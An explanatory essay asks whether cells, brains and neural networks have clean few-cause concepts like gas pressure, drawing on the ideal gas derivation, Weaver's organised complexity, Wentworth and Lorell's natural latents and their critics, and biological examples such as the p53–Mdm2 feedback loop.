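# Whether living things and neural networks have simple causes, as pressure does, or are tangled throughout

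## The question, and why pressure is the example of a clean cause

The pressure of a gas in a closed box depends only on how many molecules the box holds, how large the box is and how hot the gas is. A few-factor concept is a quantity like this, fully determined by a short list of causes. Physics has many of them, but researchers disagree about whether cells, brains or artificial neural networks have any. Artificial neural networks are programs built from many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit the data.

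Some researchers expect that these systems contain concepts that depend on only a few factors, and that people have been looking at the wrong parts. Others think the behaviour comes from vast numbers of small interacting causes, and that no better description will simplify it. A third position, borrowed from statistical physics, is that the whole may follow simple laws even though its parts stay tangled. The answer affects what people can do with these systems. With a full list of a quantity's causes, they know every way to change it and are less open to surprises than with a partial list.

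### Grades, pressure and the "horror graph"

A commenter on John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) poses the question in roughly these terms. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He plans to understand abstraction well enough to read the internal concepts of a neural network, find one that would make a good goal, and aim the network at it. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) he reports that the plan has changed little. It needs the concepts inside a network to be fairly sharp, and Wentworth argues against people who think the world's "fractal complexity", or fresh detail at every scale, makes that impossible. The commenter mostly agrees with him but explains more fully why someone might expect a mess.

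The commenter starts with school grades, which are used to predict how well a person will do at a job. Intelligence raises grades, but so do cheating and memorising a lot of material. Once good grades become the target, people put their effort into whichever of these they can influence, and grades stop tracking the ability that made them useful. By contrast, the commenter knows exactly how to raise the pressure in a box, such as by adding molecules or heating it, and there is "no other secret causal factor" that would do the same. The commenter then asks whether anything in biology or AI has causes as clean as these.

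Pressure and grades differ in more than the number of causes. Pressure also has many remote causes, since a flame, friction or sunlight can each heat a box. But all of these act through temperature, and at a given temperature, volume and number of molecules, the pressure is the same whichever of them did the heating. The routes to a good grade also meet at a single point, the marks on the exam paper, but the employer was interested in an earlier cause that lies on only one of those routes. Grades therefore have two separate problems. They have many causes, and they are used as a measure of something else. A quantity could have either problem without the other.

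The commenter recalls, without naming it, a biology paper that calls its own chart of signalling inside cells a "horror graph", one where "everything does everything to everything". Dumont, Dremier and colleagues (2002) described much the same picture across the signalling literature, though they blamed it largely on experimental methods. The commenter concedes that a concept as precise as pressure starts to look hopeless if agency, goals and the rest are summaries of billions of semi-independent causes, and if accidents of history shaped them. The commenter still expects such concepts to exist, partly because an organism has to control itself, and suspects that neurons and the like are the wrong things to treat as the basic parts.

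### From molecules to pressure

Pressure is the example because physicists can derive the list of its causes from the behaviour of the parts. OpenStax's *Pressure, Temperature, and RMS Speed*, a chapter of a university physics textbook, gives the derivation, using an approach that dates to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. The derivation starts with a rectangular box of length l whose end wall has area A, so its volume is V = Al. The box holds N molecules, each of mass m.

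One molecule flies towards the end wall with speed v_x along the length of the box. It bounces straight back at the same speed. Its momentum along the box goes from −mv_x to +mv_x, a change of 2mv_x, while its sideways motion stays as it was. Before it can strike the same wall again it has to cross the box and return, a distance of 2l, which takes a time 2l/v_x. The average force it exerts on the wall is the momentum change per hit divided by the time between hits:

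force from one molecule = 2mv_x ÷ (2l/v_x) = mv_x²/l

The speed enters twice because a faster molecule hits harder and also hits more often. Adding up all N molecules, and writing ⟨v_x²⟩ for the average of v_x² over them, gives a total force of

F = Nm⟨v_x²⟩/l

The molecules move in all directions alike, so the average squared speed ⟨v²⟩ divides equally among the three directions of space, and ⟨v_x²⟩ is one third of it. Pressure is force divided by area. Dividing by A, and using V = Al, gives

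p = Nm⟨v²⟩/3V, or pV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩

Temperature has not yet appeared, and mechanics alone does not supply it. The link comes from the measured behaviour of thin gases, which shows that a molecule's average energy of motion, ½m⟨v²⟩, equals (3/2)kT. Here T is the temperature in kelvin, counted from absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. So m⟨v²⟩ equals 3kT, and putting this into the last equation gives the ideal gas law:

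pV = NkT

The mass m has dropped out. At room temperature, 293 K, nitrogen molecules have a typical speed of 511 metres per second, while helium atoms, which weigh a seventh as much, typically move at about 1,350 metres per second. A nitrogen molecule hits the walls harder, but a helium atom hits them more often, and the two effects cancel exactly. We can therefore calculate the pressure without knowing which gas is in the box or how it got there.

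For one mole of gas, or 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, Nk is 8.31 joules per kelvin. In a box of 22.4 litres (0.0224 cubic metres) at 273 K, the freezing point of water, the law gives a pressure of 8.31 × 273 ÷ 0.0224, or about 101,000 pascals (101 kPa), which is ordinary atmospheric pressure. Heating the sealed box to 300 K raises the pressure to about 111 kPa. Keeping the gas at 273 K and either adding a tenth of a mole or squeezing the original mole into 20.4 litres produces the same rise.

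Each of these is an intervention, in which somebody changes one factor from outside while holding the others fixed, to see what it causes. The others must be held fixed because changes in them can hide the effect. If the box has a sliding lid under a constant load, heating the gas to 300 K pushes the lid outwards until the volume reaches 24.6 litres, and the pressure stays at 101 kPa. A person who only watched such boxes through warm and cold days would find no connection between temperature and pressure, and would wrongly conclude that temperature does not affect pressure.

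### Why the differences between molecules cancel

The derivation replaces N different molecules with an average, and it needs a reason why the differences can be ignored. At any moment some molecules are fast and others slow, so their contributions to the force differ widely. Write μ for the average contribution and σ for the typical spread around it (the standard deviation). The contributions of N molecules add up to about Nμ. If the molecules move independently, an unusually fast one will tend to offset an unusually slow one, and the spread of the total grows only as √N × σ. As a fraction of the total, then,

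relative fluctuation = √N σ ÷ Nμ = (σ/μ) ÷ √N

For the force on one wall of an ideal gas, σ/μ is √2, so the fractional fluctuation is about 1.4/√N. That is about 14 per cent for a hundred molecules, 0.14 per cent for a million, and two parts in a trillion for a mole. At a pressure of 101 kPa, two parts in a trillion is about two ten-millionths of a pascal. OpenStax compares the gas to a casino, whose takings vary from hour to hour but over a year come very close to what the odds predict. The pressure on a pollen grain floating in the gas does fluctuate noticeably, because so few molecules strike its small surface.

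This averaging depends on the molecules being independent. If the contributions of any two molecules have a correlation ρ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means lockstep, the spread of the total becomes σ√(N[1 + (N − 1)ρ]), and for large N the relative fluctuation levels off at (σ/μ)√ρ. Even a weak correlation, if all the parts of a system share it, therefore limits how much averaging can reduce the relative fluctuation. With ρ at only 0.01, it never falls below a tenth of the value for a single molecule, however many molecules there are.

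An ordinary gas escapes this because it meets three demanding conditions. It has a huge number of similar parts. Those parts interact weakly, since molecules are small compared with the gaps between them and exert almost no force on one another except in brief collisions. And the gas is at equilibrium, the settled state in which its overall properties no longer change. The collisions do not appear in the derivation, but they bring the gas to equilibrium by scrambling any orderly motion it started with. (A gas of self-propelled particles, such as swimming bacteria, never settles in this way.) Similarity is the least strict of the conditions. In a mixture of two ideal gases, such as helium and xenon, each exerts the pressure it would exert alone, and the pressures add, so mixing them introduces no new kind of cause.

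A full description of a mole of gas would need about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its velocity. The gas law uses only N, V and T. Replacing a detailed description with a shorter one that keeps only some of the information is called coarse-graining. Quantities like temperature and pressure, which describe a whole system without giving the state of its parts, are called macroscopic variables. N, V and T are a useful coarse-graining because the information they leave out makes no measurable difference to the pressure. A list of which molecules are in the left half of the box also leaves out most of the detail, but a moment later it can't be used to predict anything. *Causal Explanation from a Conceptual Engineering Perspective* gives the biological example of pathways, the routes that signals or chemicals follow through a cell. Researchers draw them as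 maps and compare them to highways, leaving out the molecular detail. No general derivation shows whether that detail can be ignored as safely as the positions of gas molecules.

### Three tests of a clean cause

The example of pressure suggests that any candidate few-factor concept in a cell, a brain or a network should have a short list of causes. There is no sharp cut-off, but a person should be able to keep the whole list in mind and act on it, which is possible with three causes but not with ten thousand.

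The list should also be complete, so that nothing else alters the quantity once the listed factors are fixed. This is much harder to establish, because it is a claim about everything not on the list. For the ideal gas, the derivation shows that the molecules' chemical identity and the gas's history cannot matter, because neither appears in the final formula. Biologists seldom have a derivation, so they have to intervene on one suspected cause after another, and they may never suspect one that matters.

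Finally, the relation should still hold when someone pushes hard on the quantity. This is where grades fail, and Wentworth makes a point about such failures that is easy to miss. They do not come from the measure being slightly inaccurate. Suppose that a measure f is within some small amount ε of what people really want, u, in every possible situation. Let x be the situation that scores highest on f, and y the one that is truly best. Then

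u(x) ≥ f(x) − ε ≥ f(y) − ε ≥ u(y) − 2ε

so that somebody who maximises f, however ruthlessly, loses at most 2ε. The damage comes when there are situations in which f is not even roughly right, because hard optimisation tends to find them. Wentworth's example is the Soviet nail factory. Planners who judged it by the number of nails got huge quantities of useless thumbtacks, and when they switched to weight they got big useless lumps of metal. Either measure might have served well enough for a factory that was making ordinary nails and had no reason to do anything else. A concept can therefore be approximate and still pass, provided that the approximation holds everywhere that people are likely to push.

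Pressure passes this test only over a certain range. The derivation treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. In a mole of nitrogen, the molecules' own bulk makes about 0.04 litres unavailable, which is negligible when the gas fills 22.4 litres. If the gas is compressed a hundredfold, that volume is more than a sixth of the space, and attraction between the molecules matters too. Physicists correct for both effects with the van der Waals equation, which adds one constant for bulk and one for attraction, each with its own value for each substance. The original list was therefore incomplete at high density, where it also matters which gas is in the box. But the list grew by only two entries, and both have a plain physical meaning. It would be unreasonable to hold biology to a stricter standard. A biological concept that worked across the range of conditions an organism meets,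 and needed a couple of understandable corrections outside it, would be about as clean as pressure.

### Weaver's three kinds of problem

The conditions that make averaging work in a gas do not hold in an organism, and scientists saw this long before anyone had mapped the signalling inside a cell. In *Science and Complexity* (1948), Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation sorted scientific problems into three classes. He was writing for a general scientific audience about what science had achieved and what it had not yet attempted.

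Problems of simplicity involve two variables, or at most three or four. Physical scientists concentrated on them from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, and the results included the telephone and the diesel engine. Weaver gives the example of a single ivory ball on a billiard table, whose path the physics of the time could predict. Two or three balls are much harder, and ten or fifteen are unmanageable, only because tracking so many variables in detail takes too much work.

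With millions of balls on a very large table, the problem becomes easier again. Nobody can follow one particular ball, but a physicist can say how far a ball travels on average before another hits it, or how many balls strike a given stretch of rail each second, which is in effect the pressure on the rail. In problems of this type, which Weaver calls disorganised complexity, a very large number of variables each behave erratically, yet the system as a whole has orderly average properties. The statistical method does not even require a theory of the individual events. A life insurance company can reliably predict the death rate among its customers without knowing when any one of them will die.

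The averages work only if the balls move in a disordered way. Weaver imagines lining the balls up parallel to one rail and starting them all at right angles to the row, on exactly parallel paths. They never collide with each other, and they never touch two of the rails. The number of balls is the same as before, but the averages for the disordered table are now wrong. In terms of the calculation above, the balls' motions have become correlated.

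Weaver called a third class of problems organised complexity. These problems involve a sizable number of factors that are "interrelated into an organic whole", but he insisted that the number of factors is not what sets them apart. His examples come mostly from living things: what makes an evening primrose open when it does, why the amount of manganese in an animal's diet affects its maternal instinct, and why one substance is a poison when another, with the same atoms in a mirror-image arrangement, is harmless. The last example shows the difference from a gas most clearly, because any average over the atoms would be the same for both substances. Two different proteins in a cell generally cannot swap roles the way two gas molecules can change places without affecting the pressure.

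The methods that solved the problems of simplicity also work poorly on organisms. Weaver wrote that in living things, half a dozen or several dozen quantities tend to vary at once in interconnected ways, and an experimenter can rarely hold all but two of them constant. This difficulty with intervening makes the causes hard to find, whether there are few or many.

Weaver's classes apply to questions more than to objects. Many separate organisms, counted together, can behave like a gas, even though the processes inside any one of them do not. Weaver counted the fundamental laws of heredity among the successes of statistical methods, and his example of an insurance company also depends on counting many living things. A trained neural network seems to be more like the inside of a single organism. It may have billions of connection strengths, but training has fitted them to one another, and the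 network can no longer do its task if they are shuffled at random.

Organisms and networks may still have few-factor concepts like pressure, but we cannot assume that these arise the way they do in a gas. Weaver expected science to learn to handle organised complexity within about fifty years, with the help of electronic computers and interdisciplinary teams.

Organisation could shorten a list of causes through modules. A module is a group of parts that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. If a module has only two or three inputs from outside, its output depends on those inputs and its own workings, and someone studying it can ignore the rest of the system. Pressure has a short list of causes even though a gas has no modules. In a cell, the natural candidates for modules are signalling pathways, and biologists call the effect of one pathway on another crosstalk. *Mathematical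 modeling of intracellular signaling pathways* (2006) describes a simple measure of crosstalk, the number of interactions found between pathways divided by the number possible. Two pathways of five proteins each have 25 possible cross-links, so if experiments find two of them, the crosstalk is 8 per cent, and treating the pathways as modules looks reasonable.

The same review notes that the word "crosstalk" implies that pathways are almost isolated to begin with. An alternative is to regard all of a cell's signalling molecules as one large system with no separate pathways, in which communication is the rule. Lee Bardwell, a biologist who has spent two decades on how cells keep signals apart, wrote in *Molecular Systems Biology at 20* in 2025 that extensive interconnection between pathways is ubiquitous. He thinks that much of it is probably useful, letting the cell combine signals in certain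 tissues at certain times, and that some is low-level noise that cells have ways to tolerate.

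## The view that clean structure exists and can be found

Wentworth used to hold the opposite view. As a student, he argued to a professor that biologists could take an organism apart and simulate it but should not hope for any deeper understanding, because organisms did not evolve for people to understand them. Uri Alon's book on biological circuits did much to change his mind. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he concedes that infinitely precise concepts may be impossible but argues that the remaining imprecision need not matter in practice. He suspects that belief in "fractal complexity" usually rests more on an aesthetic sense of how messy the world is than on any specific argument, so he responds to it in several different ways.

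### Errors that stay small

Wentworth uses a 2ε limit to answer people who think that concepts above the level of fundamental physics can't be trusted very far because they are all approximate. If a score is within ε of the true worth of every option, someone who picks the option with the highest score loses at most 2ε compared with choosing the best option.

Suppose the planners of the Soviet nail factory score four production plans, and the score is within 2 points of the true worth for every plan that makes real nails:

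| Plan | Score | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced mix of nails | 98 | 100 |
| Mostly medium nails | 99 | 97 |
| Mostly long nails | 81 | 80 |
| Thumbtacks | 500 | 5 |

Among the real nails, mostly medium nails score highest. The planners lose 3 points, within the guaranteed limit of 4. Once somebody thinks of thumbtacks, the same rule makes them lose 95 points. Adding another thousand rows in which score and worth agreed perfectly would not help, because a person who maximises the score always picks the one bad row.

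The same reasoning applies to short lists of causes. A quantity in a cell might depend on three strong causes and 10,000 weak ones, with each weak cause able to shift it up or down by 0.01 units. If the weak causes vary independently, they mostly cancel, and their typical combined effect is √10,000 × 0.01, or 1 unit. The three strong causes may then predict the quantity well. But if something pushes all the weak causes in the same direction, together they shift the quantity by 100 units. Natural selection and the training of a network can both push on many weak causes at once, so a short list of causes that predicts well in ordinary conditions may fail under either of them.

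A believer in fractal complexity can therefore make the stronger claim that any concept people choose as a unit of description will break down completely under some conditions. Wentworth acknowledges this argument and answers it with an example of a concept that does not break down.

### A definition that an adversary cannot get round

The example comes from his earlier essay *Why Agent Foundations?*. Engineers designing secure equipment worry that its stray radio emissions will reveal the signals inside, so they arrange for the emissions to have zero correlation with those signals. An adversary later extracts information anyway, using fourth-order statistics, which involve products of four signal values, while correlation involves products of two.

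For example, let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the emission be Y = X². The correlation is zero if the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. Both are zero here, because XY is X³ and both X³ and X average zero, so the engineers' test is satisfied. Yet an eavesdropper who picks up Y = 0 knows that X is 0. The dependence appears in fourth powers of X. The average of X²Y, which is X⁴, is 2/3, while the average of X² times the average of Y is only 4/9.

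The engineers should have required zero mutual information, which is the number of bits by which seeing Y reduces a person's uncertainty about X, on average:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) ÷ (p(x)p(y))]

In the small case this is 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to specify X. It is zero only when p(x,y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair of values. The odds on X are then the same whatever the value of Y, so no calculation on Y can help the adversary.

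Measurement can never confirm that a real device leaks exactly nothing. But small mutual information still puts a useful limit on the leak, while a small correlation does not. If at most 0.001 bits leak with each signal, and each emission depends only on the signal of that moment, then a million signals leak at most 1,000 bits.

Wentworth calls a definition this robust a "True Name". He tests a definition by showing, through proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept. He thinks that the skill of finding such definitions is rare, and that this is why many people assume they do not exist.

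The radio example refutes the claim that every concept fails under enough pressure. It is weaker evidence about cells and brains, because mathematicians were free to define mutual information to have this property, while biologists have to work with whatever quantities evolution produced. But a concept can be precise before anyone has defined it. Wentworth mentions the one-time pad, which scrambles a message with a random key as long as the message and never reused. People could see that it was secure long before anyone could prove it.

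### What collisions leave behind

Wentworth thinks chaos supports this view, unlikely as that may seem. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. For example, suppose frictionless balls 5 cm across sit about 50 cm apart on a table. A ball that sets off at an angle wrong by a small amount Δθ reaches the next ball off-centre by 50 cm × Δθ. The ball it hits then leaves at an angle wrong by roughly this distance divided by a ball's width, or 10Δθ. Each collision multiplies the error by ten, so an error of a billionth of a degree becomes a whole degree after nine collisions, and soon afterwards nobody can predict where any particular ball will be.

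The total energy is an exception. Collisions pass energy from ball to ball without changing the total, so a 1 per cent error in it at the start is still a 1 per cent error after a million collisions. In a sealed box of gas with a fixed volume and number of molecules, energy is the only property of the present state that helps to predict the distant future. The energy of an ideal gas also sets its temperature, so the quantities that still help to predict its distant future are the number of molecules (N), the volume (V) and the temperature (T), which also determine the pressure.

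Wentworth quotes Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, who says that predicting the speed of one particular molecule takes exact knowledge of the starting positions and enormous computing power. Without both, any mind, even a superintelligence, can do no better than the same statistical spread of speeds, which depends on the average energy. Minds that differ greatly in ability would therefore have reason to use the same concept.

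But organisms actively keep chaos from erasing detail. Cells proofread their DNA as they copy it, and a change to one letter in three billion can last a lifetime and affect the whole body. Similarly, the connection strengths of a neural network usually stay fixed once training ends. A defender can reply that a gene is a good abstraction, since a summary can describe just a small part of a system. That seems right, but a system with 20,000 lasting summaries is much less like a gas than a system with three. Wentworth himself treats the number of quantities that survive as a matter for experiment.

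### Bad units and the zoom error

A system can also look tangled because someone has described it in the wrong units. Wentworth's slogan for this is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". He means that the system determines which units of description work, and that people have to study it to find them. He imagines a researcher who tries to represent a neural network as a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The tree has to be gigantic, so the researcher concludes that the network is hopelessly complicated.

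Even a trivial rule can mislead people in this way. Suppose a rule takes two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" whenever x is larger. A decision tree that can test only one number at a time has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. With about 50 tests it still gets one case in a hundred wrong, and halving the error takes twice as many tests. If the tree can test the difference x − y, it gets every case right with one test.

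Boundaries between modules can be just as arbitrary. In a conversation that Wentworth retells, one team at a company piles up rocks and another tests widgets, and management has decided that they need to consult each other only about office space. The widget testers propose getting rid of all the rocks and installing a giant resonator that will shake the whole building, and their manager approves because neither plan affects office space.

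The commenter who asked about pressure suspects that much of the intuition that biology is ad hoc comes from a "zoom error". A thrown ball would also look wild to someone watching its particles, but the ball follows a smooth arc. The forces between its atoms come in equal and opposite pairs, so they cancel over the whole ball. If we ignore the air, only gravity is left, and the ball's height above the hand after t seconds is vt − ½gt², where v is its upward speed at launch and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

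This cancellation is exact however strongly the atoms interact, so it is more robust than the averaging in a gas. No comparable law makes the interactions between a cell's proteins cancel. The ball shows that a mess at one level is poor evidence of a mess at a higher one, but it is still an open question whether a cell has a simple higher level.

### Natural latents

"Find the right units" is not much use as advice unless people can recognise the right units when they see them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a mathematical criterion. (David Lorell is Wentworth's main collaborator on this theory.) A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Take two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

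- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Λ accounts for everything that one part reveals about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature very nearly meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their average energy gives the temperature to about five parts in a billion. If two such samples come from opposite ends of a sealed room, either is enough to determine the temperature that precisely. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one sample give no information about those in the other.

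Other candidates fail one condition or the other. A full list of the molecular motions in the first sample satisfies mediation trivially, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second sample. A record of whether the air is above 300 K is easy to get from either sample, but it leaves out most of what the two samples have in common.

The main theorem is that any latent M that satisfies mediation determines any latent R that satisfies redundancy. The proof is short in the exact case, where R is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so R is independent of itself. Only a constant can be independent of itself, so fixing M also fixes R.

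Suppose that two people agree on every prediction about the two parts but explain them with different internal concepts. If one person's concept is a natural latent, it is a function of the other person's concepts, provided those explain all of the interaction between the parts. If both use natural latents, the two concepts are the same up to relabelling. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee, because the other person could always choose X₁ itself, or X₂, as the explanation. Any theory that fully explained what distant samples of the gas have in common would therefore contain temperature in some form, so temperature is more than a human convention.

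Real systems meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for that. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats the process. The two results nearly always match, except when the bias is very close to even. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

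Many systems have no natural latent. Suppose two switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and they agree nine times out of ten. The pair has four possible states, and any summary computed from them groups those states in one of 15 ways. Putting all four in one group leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. With any other grouping, if two people each see only one switch, their uncertainties about the summary add up to at least 0.47 bits. Crosstalk could easily produce a loose connection like this, so it is unclear whether the parts of a cell have natural latents.

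### How far the theorems reach

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed an earlier version of the theory. They agreed that the universe has good short summaries, but thought the theorems gave little support to the main claims. Wentworth accepted several of their criticisms.

The most important limitation for few-factor concepts is that the theorems do not show that the summaries are short. A natural latent might consist of ten thousand numbers. Wentworth once wrote that this part of the claim was "basically proven", but in his reply he called that overexcited. The 2025 conditions do not limit the size either. They also concern what an observer can infer and do not determine what would happen under an intervention, so a researcher could identify a natural latent and still have no list of the factors that change it.

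The critics also pointed out that the results depend on how the system is divided into parts. Suppose two particles are either both about 10 cm to the left of a mark or both about 10 cm to the right, and each jitters slightly and independently, following a bell curve of the same width. You can tell the side from either particle's position, so the side is very nearly a natural latent. But a physicist might equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles. The gap is independent of the midpoint and can't be used to infer the side, so these two parts share no information.

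Wentworth replied that the sensible way to divide a system is by physical locality. He argued that nearby patches of space belong together and that it makes no sense to use variables that blend several distant ones. The critics answered that physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, which blends all of them. Locality is a better guide in some systems than in others.

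Tissues sit side by side, but a signalling molecule can diffuse across a cell and meet most of the others. In many neural networks, each unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, so no two units in a layer are closer together than any others. An analyst then has to choose the parts on grounds other than closeness, which raises the problem of units again at an earlier step.

Another gap is that the 2025 theorems guarantee that a translation between two people's concepts exists, but not that anyone can compute it. For example, cryptographers use scrambling functions that are easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so the two are equivalent in information theory, even though nobody can feasibly recover the original. A network could in principle hold a natural latent in a similarly scrambled form. Wentworth agreed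 that this was a real gap.

Another objection was that the theorems held only at infinite distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner gave the example of a turning gear, whose speed is obvious from a few feet away but lost in noise in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed with this objection too, but it has since weakened because the newer theorems apply to finite systems and have explicit error limits.

Those limits assume that the two people make the same predictions, and near-agreement is not always enough. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine two observers of a channel that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being right, about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about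 50 bits, yet one observer's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and the other's is empty. This may not be a fault in the theory, since the observers believe very different things about the channel, but it means that a small divergence between two models does not guarantee that they share concepts.

### Whether the claim can fail

When a search for clean concepts fails, a supporter can always say that the searchers used the wrong units. No number of failures can therefore prove that a system has no units that would simplify it, although one success would show that such units exist. A failure should count for more when the search was more thorough.

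Natural latents help here because the conditions they must meet are fixed in advance. A researcher can name the parts and the proposed latent, measure how far each condition is from holding, and find that the latent fits badly. Few people had tried this when Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their critique. They worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the idea. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly before building a case that would satisfy sceptics. One of the critics later wrote that the criticisms still stood, and that people seemed to be discussing natural abstractions much less.

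A thorough search is possible only in very small systems. For the two switches, a person can check all 15 groupings by hand. In 2026 Lorell published a computer-checked proof that extends negative results from such searches to summaries with some randomness. The total error of these summaries can be at most 1,771 times smaller than that of the best summary computed without randomness, and contributors have since lowered that limit to 96. But six switches, three in each part, already have 64 joint states and more than 10⁶⁰ ways to group them. In a cell or a trained network, a failed search will always leave nearly all the candidates untried, so the best evidence for Wentworth's view has to come from clean concepts that researchers have found.

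## The view that the tangle is real

Nobody has proved that organisms or neural networks are tangled throughout. People who think they are have several independent reasons, which support conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that no simple description covers everything in a system at once, which is true even of a gas. A stronger conclusion is that the system has no simple parts, so it can't be divided into pieces that each do one job. The strongest is that it has no simple laws, so no quantity in it, at any level, has a short and complete list of causes. Only this last conclusion would rule out concepts that depend on only a few factors, as pressure does.

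### Patches on patches

The most familiar reason to think the tangle is real is that natural selection keeps whatever helps an organism to reproduce, whether or not a biologist could follow the design. *Spaghetti Towers*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2018), describes the likely result. Some person or process builds part A. Part B is later built on top of it and comes to rely on details of A that nobody intended as supports. Changing A might now break B, so the next improvement is a part C that works around them both. After enough rounds, almost any change to an early part breaks something, and the only safe option is to add more parts.

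eukaryote sees this pattern in company software and in bureaucracies, and thinks that all of biology works this way. The essay borrows an example from the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who gave a half-joking account of how the brain lowers the level of a signalling chemical. It first raises a different chemical, which raises the original one, which then acts on receptors that reduce its own level. A drug aimed at one step of such a chain can easily disturb something unrelated, such as the patient's eyesight. A commenter adds the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which reaches the voice box by way of the chest, where it loops under a large artery. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long.

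Other comments help explain why such piles grow and last. If a design rests on 69 shortcuts, each with a 99 per cent chance of causing no trouble, the chance that none causes trouble is 0.99 to the power of 69, or just under a half. And selection can remove a bad arrangement only if small steps lead to a better one and the system keeps working throughout, as the nerve had to in every ancestor of the giraffe.

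Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. Ruthenis argues that a patched system that performs well must have come to reflect the structure of its domain. The system looks like an arbitrary mess to a stranger, but a programmer who knows a nightmarish database well can navigate it. A comment on eukaryote's essay similarly argues that even if changes are random, selection keeps the ones that suit the task, so the task's regularities accumulate in the result.

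A system can perform well without much internal structure. A printed table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers gives perfect answers but contains no procedure for multiplying. However, the table needs 810,000 entries, while the method taught in school fits on a page and works for numbers of any length. A system too small to store every answer separately has to use whatever regularities it can. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits and the body has tens of trillions of cells, so the genome can't contain a separate instruction for each cell. This partly supports Ruthenis, but the domain may itself be irregular, and even a regular domain allows many encodings that no programmer would recognise.

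The spaghetti-tower argument therefore best supports the claim that the parts of an organism will rarely have one job each. It has little bearing on laws at a higher level. Alexander's roundabout chain still ends with less of the chemical, and the relation between its first and last steps could be simple however many steps lie between them.

### Causes that fail the usual tests

Biologists usually look for a cause that is "necessary and sufficient" for an outcome. To test whether a gene is necessary, they knock it down, reducing its activity. To test whether it is sufficient, they overexpress it, making the cell produce more of its protein than usual. In *Rethinking Causation for Data-intensive Biology* (2020), the Yale biologist Douglas Brash argues that this strategy fails in complex organisms because their causes run in loops, cancel each other out and cross between levels of organisation,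 and because effects are often out of proportion to their causes.

Suppose a cell divides if genes A and B are both active, or if genes C and D are both active. When all four are active, knocking out any one leaves the other pair working, so no gene looks necessary. When all four are inactive, switching on any one does nothing, so no gene looks sufficient. These eight experiments find no cause, although the four genes completely determine whether the cell divides. *Empirical methods that provide physical descriptions of dynamic cellular processes* describes this danger with redundant parts, which can seem to have no causal role because other processes make up for their loss.

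Knocking out two genes at a time would reveal the pattern, since the cell stops dividing for four of the six possible pairs. But 20,000 genes make about 200 million pairs. According to *The case against simplistic genetic explanations of evolution*, biologists lack adequate tools for working out how more than three or four DNA sequences act together.

One of Brash's own examples is the question of what caused a cell to become a tumour. The answer often involves p53, a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing or makes them destroy themselves. In *A Mess of Causes*, Talbott (2019), a critic of mechanistic biology, quotes a specialist review that calls p53 a master sensor controlling many functions of the cell. The review then calls a loop between p53 and another protein, Mdm2, the master that controls p53. In this loop, p53 makes the cell produce more Mdm2, and Mdm2 makes the cell destroy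 p53.

A simple model shows how such a loop confuses the usual tests. Let p and m be the levels of p53 and Mdm2. The cell makes p53 at a rate s, Mdm2 removes it at a rate kmp, and the level of Mdm2 settles at m = cp, where k and c are constants. When production and removal balance,

s = kmp = kcp², so p = √(s/kc)

Doubling the production of p53 raises its level by only 41 per cent, because the extra p53 leads to more Mdm2, which destroys p53. If cells differ in how fast they make p53, those with more Mdm2 will also have more p53, so someone who observed the cells without intervening might conclude that Mdm2 protects p53.

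The effect of a part can also depend on what else is present. Two research groups reported in 1995 that mouse embryos without the protein Mdm2 die early, but survive if they also lack the protein p53. *Systems Biology* notes that a signal in a developing embryo works only if the tissue receiving it is in the right state. Causes also run in both directions between parts and the whole. In a pacemaker cell of the heart, channel proteins let charged atoms through the membrane, which changes the voltage across the whole cell, and the voltage in turn opens and closes the channels.

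The loop does not lengthen the list of causes. In the model, the level of p53 depends on just s, k and c, even though no protein can be singled out as the controlling one. A real cell's list is longer because the cell regulates p53 in many more ways.

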